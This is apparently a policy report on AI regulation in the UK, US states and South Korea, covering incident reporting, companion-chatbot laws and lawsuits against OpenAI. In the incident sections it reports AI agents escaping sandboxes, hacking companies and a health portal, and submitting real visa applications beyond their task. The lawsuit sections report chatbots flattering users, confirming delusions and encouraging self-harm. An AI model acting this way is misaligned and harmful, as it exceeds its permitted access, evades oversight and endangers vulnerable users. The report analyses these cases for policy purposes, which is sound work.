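Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) sets out which kinds the Act covers:

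| Type of chatbot | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Lets users share its answers or images with other users of the service | Yes, as a user-to-user service |
| Searches several websites or databases for its answers | Yes, as a search service |
| Makes pornographic images for one user | Yes, but mainly through a duty to check ages |
| Talks to one user and draws only on its own model | No |

A covered user-to-user or search service must assess and reduce risks, much as X must in the Grok case, and must also make harmful content easy to report. In an earlier letter to providers, Ofcom recommended, among other measures, that they make a named person accountable for compliance.

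The UK's definition of search is quite wide. Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act* explains that a chatbot meets it if it has a tool for searching more than one website or database. But the safety duties for search services concern the content people find in or through search results. As with ChatGPT in the EU, it is therefore arguable whether the duties cover an answer the model gives without searching.

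The gap also creates a bad incentive, because a small company could avoid the Act by leaving web search out of its companion app, even though its users might then get less reliable answers. Two ministers acknowledged in March 2026 that the Act applies unevenly to generative AI (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). By then the gap had limited Ofcom's Grok investigation to X.

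### The government's plan to close the gap

Parliament considered two solutions in 2026. In March the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. The government was expected to resist this and preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, according to the law firm RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act through regulations. The law firm Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that the Act also created a chatbot offence, but the government's later announcement mentions only the power to extend the rules.

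According to Hanson and Levitt, that power covers two kinds of risk: that an AI service generates illegal content, such as child abuse images, and that someone uses it to commit or facilitate serious offences listed in the Online Safety Act. The second matters for fraud, because a fake bank letter may look harmless until somebody sends it to a victim. Filters that judge only the text would often miss such letters, so a provider might also need to watch for accounts that produce hundreds of them.

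The amendment would let ministers alter any provision of the Online Safety Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content without a new act of Parliament, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*, which quotes a critic of such wide-ranging powers. The main argument for these powers is speed, since new kinds of AI service appear much faster than new statutes.

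The UK government published its plans for AI chatbots on 8 December 2026. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the government wants to create a new category of AI services under Ofcom's supervision, and that it has already decided to close the gap in the law and is consulting on how to do so. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) says the consultation also covers image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. Providers would have to assess and reduce the risk that their services produce illegal content. The maximum fine would be the same as the one X already faces.

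*UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (The News International, 2026) mentions targeted exemptions. Some seem reasonable, such as one for a shop's chatbot that can only track parcels. An exemption for all small companies would be harder to defend, because a companion app with few staff can still harm its users.

The proposals deal with illegal content, which includes encouraging suicide, but much of what worries parents is legal. A companion chatbot probably breaks no criminal law by flattering a 14-year-old until she stops seeing her friends, or by praising her for skipping meals. The News International reports that separate restrictions are coming, including a ban on sexual chatbot conversations with minors and compulsory breaks for users under 18. Neither of these measures would directly address that flattery or praise.

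The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Until the regulations take effect, the provider of a standalone chatbot that meets none of the Act's definitions has no duties under it.

### Test results or the provider's account

Regulators in the EU, Australia and the UK mostly start with the provider's own written account of itself. The three regimes differ in who checks that account and what the regulator can demand when it has doubts.

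| | Does the law require tests? | What the regulator normally receives | What it can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Digital Services Act | Testing algorithms is one suggested measure | Risk assessment, independent audit and the provider's reply | Supporting documents, explanations of tests, access to algorithms |
| Australia | Yes, for high-impact generative AI services | No routine copy of the test results | Risk assessments, compliance reports and answers to formal notices |
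| UK, services already covered | Ofcom's guidance suggests product tests as evidence for riskier services | The provider's risk assessment, in most cases on request | Internal records and live demonstrations of how a system works |

The EU has the strongest routine check, because an independent firm sees the underlying evidence before the Commission reads the report. But OpenAI pays the auditors, and an audit of the whole service may devote only a few pages to suicide or sexual content. Australia most clearly requires testing, but eSafety has to ask for the results, and it may not ask for the right ones if it doesn't know that a company ran a certain test and scored badly. The UK has the same problem, although Ofcom can observe a service directly, as it did when it used its own accounts to examine Grok on X.

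The UK could improve on the EU and Australia because it hasn't written its regulations yet. It could require each provider of a high-risk service to send Ofcom a list of every safety test it ran in the past year, including the ones it failed. For each test, the list would give the questions, the number of attempts and the number of harmful answers. Ofcom could then repeat a few of the tests with its own accounts. Small companies would need a shorter version, but they should already have most of this information if they test their chatbots.

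## Frontier model laws in the United States and South Korea

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to red-team them and give the results to the federal government. The order also directed NIST to write procedures for these tests, IAPP reported. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Since then, states have passed the main American laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

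Two earlier California attempts to regulate AI, both in 2024, did not become law. One bill would have required generative AI providers to conduct regular red-teaming exercises, but only to test how well watermarks in AI-generated content withstand attack. The other, SB 1047, was much broader and aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a working group to draw up a new policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed.

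### California: publish a framework and keep to it

Newsom signed that bill on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Computation used for later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

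The law is about catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
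- evaded the control of its developer or user

The law therefore does not cover Grok's sexualised images or a chatbot that encourages one user to harm herself. It also excludes the risk from information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it applies safeguards, and how it uses outsiders to assess both the risks and the safeguards. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

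Every frontier developer must publish a report by the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators can say so and still meet this requirement.

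Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. Staff can use a powerful model for months before its public release, so a report on release day would come too late for these risks. An earlier draft would have made these assessments public, but late amendments made the summaries confidential, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

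None of these duties specifies which test a company must run. Suppose one large developer commits in its framework to four weeks of attacks by an outside red team before every release, while another says only that it will consider outside testing where appropriate. If both skip the outside test, only the first has broken the law, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend the second wording. Publishing the frameworks partly offsets this incentive, because customers and researchers can compare them, but the law sets no minimum for what a developer must promise.

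The law lets developers choose an easy test, but they may not report a failure as a pass. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

California's law relies partly on whistleblowers to expose false reports. It requires no audits and does not itself give officials the power to test a model. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained. Under the final law, a developer may not punish employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the attorney general about a violation or a serious danger. Late amendments removed contractors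 from this protection, so an outside red-teamer who reports a failed test may be less protected than an employee who does the same.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. The same late amendments cut that maximum from $10 million. For a company with yearly turnover of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of turnover, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report incidents as required faces no civil penalty under the act.

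### New York: faster reports and a dedicated office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. The version that passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people (Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). A court could then have had to decide whether a model was safe enough, regardless of what its developer had promised.

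Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to changes, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments removed the ban. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Hochul's objection had merit, because "unreasonable risk" gives an engineer little guidance, but lawmakers could have defined the term more closely, for instance by naming the dangerous abilities a developer must test for.

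The amended act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies most of California's text, including the definitions of a frontier model and catastrophic risk, but differs in some useful ways.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
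| Most critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another that the developer sets | Every three months, or another that the state agrees to |
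| Registration | None | Disclosure statement at least every two years, and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A developer that discovers a critical safety incident on Monday, 1 March 2027 must report it to New York within 72 hours, by Thursday, and to California within 15 days, by 16 March. A company that operates in both states will probably send both reports on Thursday.

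A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will run the system. It can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so it could probably make developers disclose how many red-team attacks they tried and how many succeeded. It is less clear whether it could order a particular test, since the act mentions only reporting and publication. Large developers will fund the office, so it won't have to compete for public money every year as the EU's AI Office does. A large developer that operates a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement risks a fine of $1,000 a day.

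### South Korea: safety duties with deferred fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, describes South Korea as the first country to formally establish safety requirements for frontier AI. The EU's duties for advanced models are older, but they apply across a bloc of countries rather than in a single one.

Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that the act has separate rules for different kinds of AI. Generative AI must meet transparency rules, while Article 32 imposes safety duties on "high-performance" AI, which the government's decree defines mainly by a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the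 Ministry of Science and ICT. Articles 33 to 35 cover "high-impact" AI, a category that depends on what people use a system for. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall under both sets of rules.

Like the American laws, Article 32 doesn't prescribe a test. The main difference is that results under Article 32 go to a ministry, whereas California and New York make developers publish summaries. The ministry has also issued guidelines on advanced AI safety, according to the US government's International Trade Administration.

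During a grace period of at least one year, the ministry will generally defer investigations and fines for breaches of these duties, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations. A developer that skips its risk assessment is therefore unlikely to be investigated or fined until serious harm has occurred, even though the law is intended to prevent accidents. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes the ministry as describing the grace period's intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

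The ministry had a practical reason to wait, because companies had hardly any time to prepare for the final details. Its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* was open for comments until 22 December 2025, one month before the act took effect. The ministry also planned a task force from February 2026 to review possible revisions of the act (Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*).

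Even after the grace period, fines will be a weak threat. The maximum is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists violating a corrective order, refusing an inspection and failing to appoint a domestic representative among the grounds for a fine. A developer with poor safeguards would probably have to ignore an order to fix them before it paid anything. The order matters more than the fine, because it could require a company to repeat a bad test or strengthen a filter.

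### The incidents of 2026 and the reporting threshold

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. California officials said the incident did not meet the mandatory reporting threshold under SB 53, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief GovAI published in September.

The reason lies in the definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four parts:

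- Somebody accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

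The break-in injured nobody and did no serious harm to property, which rules out the first three. The fourth doesn't require injury but does require deception, and an agent that finds and uses an unsecured way out of its test environment may not have deceived anyone. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold. New York's law and Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the beginning of 2027, use essentially the same definition, so their 72-hour deadlines would not have changed this.

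What the public learned therefore depended largely on the companies. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and allowed an outside investigation. It was much slower to report that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

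GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases and rules on which data developers must preserve. These changes are sensible, because other developers could learn something about their own sandboxes from the Hugging Face incident even though nobody was hurt. The main risk is that developers would overwhelm a small state office with trivial reports. A law could limit this by requiring monthly totals for minor near misses and full reports only for serious ones.

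### Voluntary access and the October reporting mandate

Federal policy in 2026 relied mostly on agreements with companies. An executive order in June set up voluntary testing of models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA) and a centre in the Commerce Department carry out the tests, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's news page. Biden's order had instead required developers to share their own test results. Government testing gives officials better evidence if they get enough access and time.

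In August the White House invited AI companies to review its new safety framework (SiliconANGLE, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, 2026). A month later Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.

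The tone changed on 9 October, just after Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The model's task was to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real one, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of the applications.

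The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump had recently created, responded with a statement, which is printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force said companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm, and that this "notification and remediation process is not optional". But the statement cites no statute, doesn't define an incident and names no penalty. It is hard to see what a court could enforce, though companies that sell AI to the government may have firmer duties under their contracts.

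At its first official meeting on 15 October, the task force started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

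The next day, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published a much more careful document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The agencies ask companies to red-team the controls that contain an agent before relying on them, and to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. They also say companies should use AI systems as red-teamers only where an agent that exceeds its instructions could not harm critical systems, which is a reasonable precaution after the summer's break-ins.

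The guidance also defines a "control incident". This is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the operator's limits on its task or human oversight. Nobody outside the company has to be affected. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The difference from the state laws is large:

| What happened | Critical safety incident under state law? | Control incident under the federal guidance? |
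|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | No, according to California officials | Very likely |
| Anthropic's model submitted real visa applications | Almost certainly not, since it harmed nobody | Probably, as Hoefer also thinks |
| An agent follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page | Only if it causes grave harm or meets the deception test | No, because an adversary instructed it |

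The states' reporting duties are binding but use a narrow definition, while the federal agencies' broader definition is not binding. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly equivalent to the act's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but failing to meet it violates the California act. New York's law has a similar provision. A voluntary federal guideline could therefore become enforceable against a company that opted into it, although companies have little reason to choose a definition that makes them report more.

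Congress could add federal requirements or override the state laws. A House bill introduced on 25 June would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026)), but at the end of November Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts. The title of Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) suggests that lawyers were already debating whether federal law would override state laws when Hochul signed the RAISE Act. SB 53 expressly states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, though a task force's statement or a set of voluntary practices would be unlikely to have that effect.

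### Legal protection for companies that find their own faults

A company that tests thoroughly creates evidence that can be used against it. Hoefer observes that a candid incident report may show exactly what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which helps other developers prevent a repeat but also helps a plaintiff or prosecutor. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, which keeps the reports from journalists and competitors but not from the attorney general, who may sue the company.

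Colorado tried to address this problem in its 2024 law on high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. As enacted that year, the law gave a company a defence if it discovered a violation through red-teaming, user feedback or internal review, cured it, and otherwise followed a recognised risk management framework such as NIST's. This was stricter than IAPP's summary, which said companies could comply by showing that they had done adversarial testing or red-teaming.

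A red team might find that a recruitment tool marks down applicants who took time off to raise children. If the company corrects the tool and the attorney general later sues over the earlier rejections, the defence means that the red team's report, which could otherwise be the state's best evidence, helps to protect the company.

This gives companies a reason to test seriously, because a red team that finds nothing provides no defence when a fault turns up later. But the applicants whom the tool rejected before the correction still lost their chance at a job, and the defence could leave the state unable to penalise the company for it. A legislature could reduce this problem by allowing the defence only if the company compensates the people affected.

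In mid-November 2026 the Super Intelligence Force moved towards a similar approach for incident reports. According to Emergent, it advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily disclose critical security incidents, because older standards might discourage companies from sharing information. Only about five weeks earlier, the task force had warned that it would not tolerate delayed notification. Its advice doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so a company's lawyers may still tell it to write as little as possible.

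GovAI recommends piloting such "safe harbor" arrangements for candid, early reports. It would also require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, and have regulators check that they carry out the plan. Without this second condition, a company with poor monitoring could qualify as easily as one that noticed the problem the same day, as long as it reported quickly after discovery. An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip in July 2026, but the company detected it only in late September and notified the police in early October. Regulators could require such a company to show that it has since improved its monitoring, for example by repeating the test and measuring how long its staff take to notice.

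## Companion chatbots: US state laws, attorneys general and lawsuits

The state frontier laws cover only catastrophic risks, so states use other laws to deal with chatbots that harm individual users. States have passed separate laws on companion chatbots, and attorneys general are now using older consumer protection laws against OpenAI.

### How long conversations go wrong

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI quotes from his parents' lawsuit, which alleges that ChatGPT told Raine it wouldn't try to talk him out of his feelings, and wrote a suicide note for him. The suit also says that when he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where somebody might find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to.

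Other users have come to believe things that aren't true. Allan Brooks, who never finished high school, spent weeks discussing a supposed mathematical breakthrough with ChatGPT. He repeatedly asked whether it was real, and ChatGPT assured him that it was. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

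A third harm is sexual contact with minors. A letter to AI companies from 42 state and territorial attorneys general (December 2025) describes chatbots with adult personas that pursued romantic relationships with children and told them to hide the relationships from their parents.

Single-question tests miss much of this. A tester who sends one message about suicide and gets a hotline number learns how the chatbot answers an opening message, but Brooks's chatbot was responding to weeks of earlier messages. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. Many harmful replies also look fine out of context. For example, "You're right to trust your instincts" is reasonable advice for someone choosing a flat but dangerous for a man who thinks his mother is poisoning him.

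Heavy use also makes rare failures likely. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is seriously harmful. A test with 1,000 separate questions would find one such reply on average, and the model would easily pass a Chinese-style test. But a user who gets 50 replies a night for 30 nights has a 78% chance of at least one harmful reply (1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰). This assumes that failures are independent, which is unlikely. A chatbot that accepts a user's delusion one night will probably build on it the next, so failures may be concentrated among the most vulnerable users.

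### California and New York, duty by duty

California's governor signed SB 243 in October 2025, and New York's law took effect on 5 November that year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, along with some video game characters and smart speakers. ChatGPT probably counts as a companion under this definition, although OpenAI offers it as a general assistant. China's rules on human-like services are less clear about whether they cover general assistants.

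New York's law covers systems that simulate a human relationship through sustained, personalised conversations, according to Mitrani, in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

| Duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol for preventing such content, including referral to a crisis service when a user expresses suicidal thoughts | A protocol with reasonable efforts to detect and address such thoughts, including a referral |
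| Publication | Details of the protocol on the company's website | None |
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | At the start of a session and every three hours |
| Breaks | A reminder at least every three hours for known minors, on by default | None |
| Sexual content | Reasonable measures to protect known minors | None |
| Yearly report | From 1 July 2027 | None |
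| Enforcement | Injured people can sue | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |

The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires companies to have a protocol for detecting what users say about suicide or self-harm. California's protocol must also prevent the chatbot from producing such content. If a chatbot raised the subject of suicide with a user who had said nothing about it, New York's protocol would not be triggered, but California's should still apply.

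Neither law requires a company to test its protocol. A company could install a filter that recognises "I want to kill myself" but misses a user who has started giving away his belongings. New York's "reasonable efforts" standard would make it hard to defend a filter that the company knew was poor, but the law doesn't require the company to check how well the filter works. Publication in California helps a little, since researchers can read the protocol and test it themselves.

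California's protections for children have two gaps. The duties apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor, so a company that never asks for ages may avoid them. The rule on sexual content covers explicit images and statements that directly tell the child to engage in sexual conduct, so it might not cover a written romance between an adult persona and a 13-year-old.

The right to sue is California's strongest enforcement tool. Anyone injured by a violation can seek a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The fees matter because few lawyers would otherwise take a case worth $1,000. But the user must show that the violation caused an injury, so a parent who merely discovers that the reminders don't work probably can't sue.

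### What California's yearly reports will leave out

Companies must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their protocols, and the office will publish data from the reports.

The number of referrals doesn't show how well a safeguard works. Suppose two companies each report 10,000 referrals, but users expressed suicidal thoughts in 11,000 conversations at the first company and 40,000 at the second. The first company would have made referrals in 91% of the conversations that needed one, and the second in 25%.

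An earlier version of the bill would have made companies disclose more. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, it required them to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, and to undergo regular audits by an independent third party. Amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its supporters, according to a later legislative analysis.

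The final law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts. A company could satisfy this by having clinicians review a random sample of conversations, including ones its filter didn't flag. This review would show how many users the filter misses, but the law doesn't require the company to include that figure in its report.

In 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots from being made available to children if they were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or certain other harms. The bill would have regulated results, whereas SB 243 mostly requires procedures. A follow-up bill on children's safety passed the California Senate by 39 votes to 0 and reached an Assembly committee on 1 July 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). A bill in the New York State Senate would ban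 companion features that legislators consider unsafe for minors.

### What 42 attorneys general asked for

The attorneys general sent their letter on 9 December 2025 to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the makers of Replika and Character.AI. Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the coalition, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). They wanted the companies to commit to 16 changes by 16 January 2026.

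| Subject | Main demands |
|---|---|
| Testing | "Reasonable and appropriate" safety tests before a model's release |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent audits that regulators can review; access for academics and civil society before release, with freedom to publish |
| Publication | Test results before each rollout; a public log of incidents and fixes; statistics on complaints |
| Recall | Withdrawal of a model if the company can't stop dangerous outputs |
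| Management | Named executives responsible for safety; safety decisions kept separate from revenue |

The letter focuses on "sycophantic" outputs, which are meant to win the user's approval, and "delusional" outputs, which it defines as anything false or likely to mislead, including outputs that make the chatbot seem human. The definition of "delusional" is far too broad to be a useful test, because it treats a wrong date for a battle the same as telling a user they can fly. A better definition would cover replies that support a dangerous false belief after the user has shown signs of holding it.

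Companies can meet the demand for recall fairly easily when the chatbot runs on their own servers. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. It is harder to decide in advance which test result or how many complaints should trigger a recall, and the letter doesn't give a number.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* notes that joint letters like this have no legal force. But the letter names existing duties that the companies may be violating, such as warning users of risks and not selling defective products. Companies that received it will find it harder to claim in court that they didn't know about the danger.

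The first public reactions to the letter revealed little. OpenAI issued a statement and Microsoft declined to comment (Friedman, 2025, *Tech Companies Should Curb Sycophantic and Delusional AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*). Florida and five of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 had signed the letter.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, had already ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The FTC can issue such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Companies must answer, so the FTC can obtain internal test results that the attorneys general could only request. But such a study doesn't itself require a company to fix anything.

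### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The suit has ten counts, including negligence, public nuisance and violations of the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

The most specific allegation about testing concerns GPT-4o, the model Raine and Brooks used. Florida claims OpenAI moved up the launch to beat Google by a day, and replaced months of necessary testing with a one-week evaluation. Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The complaint quotes OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, as admitting the process was "squeezed".

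If this is true, it is a serious failure, but a longer test in 2024 might not have prevented all the later harm. The flattering update came about a year after the launch. The preparedness team was looking for catastrophic risks, so more time wouldn't necessarily have led it to test how GPT-4o treats a suicidal teenager after 500 messages. OpenAI needed to test for that specific harm, and to repeat the test whenever it changed the model's personality or memory.

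Florida's complaint also criticises ChatGPT's protection of children, saying that the free version doesn't check ages. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, but they work only if the family links the accounts, and parents receive alerts only in "limited situations". Part of this may be out of date, because OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, two months after the suit.

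Much of the complaint relies on press reports and other people's lawsuits, so its account of what happened inside OpenAI is still unproven. Florida may find it easier to show that the company misled consumers, because it can compare OpenAI's advertising claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" with the results of the company's own tests. To do so, the state may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

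OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use every day for legitimate purposes. The suit refers to two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly consulted ChatGPT. OpenAI said its models repeatedly encouraged both men to seek real-world support, including from mental health professionals (*Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*).

OpenAI and Florida could both be right about those conversations, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a therapist and still give dangerous help in a later reply. California's yearly reports would include any crisis service referrals from such a conversation in the company's total, but would not show what else the chatbot told the user.

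Florida is seeking damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation and a permanent ban on the practices it describes, including offering a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing". If the court granted the ban in those words, OpenAI would have to test its products without knowing what the court considers adequate. The order would be much more useful if it specified which harms to test for, how long the test conversations should be and how many failures are allowed.

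### Eight more states

Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and imitate compassion, which encourages users to trust it and talk to it for longer. They allege that ChatGPT then reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and in some cases encourages users to hurt themselves or others, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

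The states want courts to order OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works, strengthen its protections, and pay penalties and damages. Some also want limits on the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that they are aligned with human values. That request has little to do with lonely teenagers' conversations with ChatGPT, and there is no agreed test for such alignment. Including the request could slow the stronger part of the case.

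*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all of the states suing except Arizona have Republican attorneys general. The group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who joined litigation against Meta in 2023. OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits and one from British Columbia, so it has to defend the same safeguards in many courts at once.

OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading" protections for different age groups, including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It listed these protections without saying how often they work. OpenAI also wants states to make policies for the whole industry instead of one company. That is a fair point about legislation, because a child who leaves ChatGPT can open another chatbot in seconds, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled its own customers.

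### How a lawsuit can expose internal tests

Before a civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. Florida could ask for the GPT-4o test plan, the results, and any messages in which staff requested more time. These would largely settle whether the evaluation took only a week. The states could also ask whether OpenAI ever tested long conversations with distressed users, what it found, and whether it released the model anyway.

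Earlier litigation has brought out material that OpenAI would probably not have published. Florida's complaint cites a deposition of Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, and diary entries that its president, Greg Brockman, had to read to a jury in Elon Musk's case against the company.

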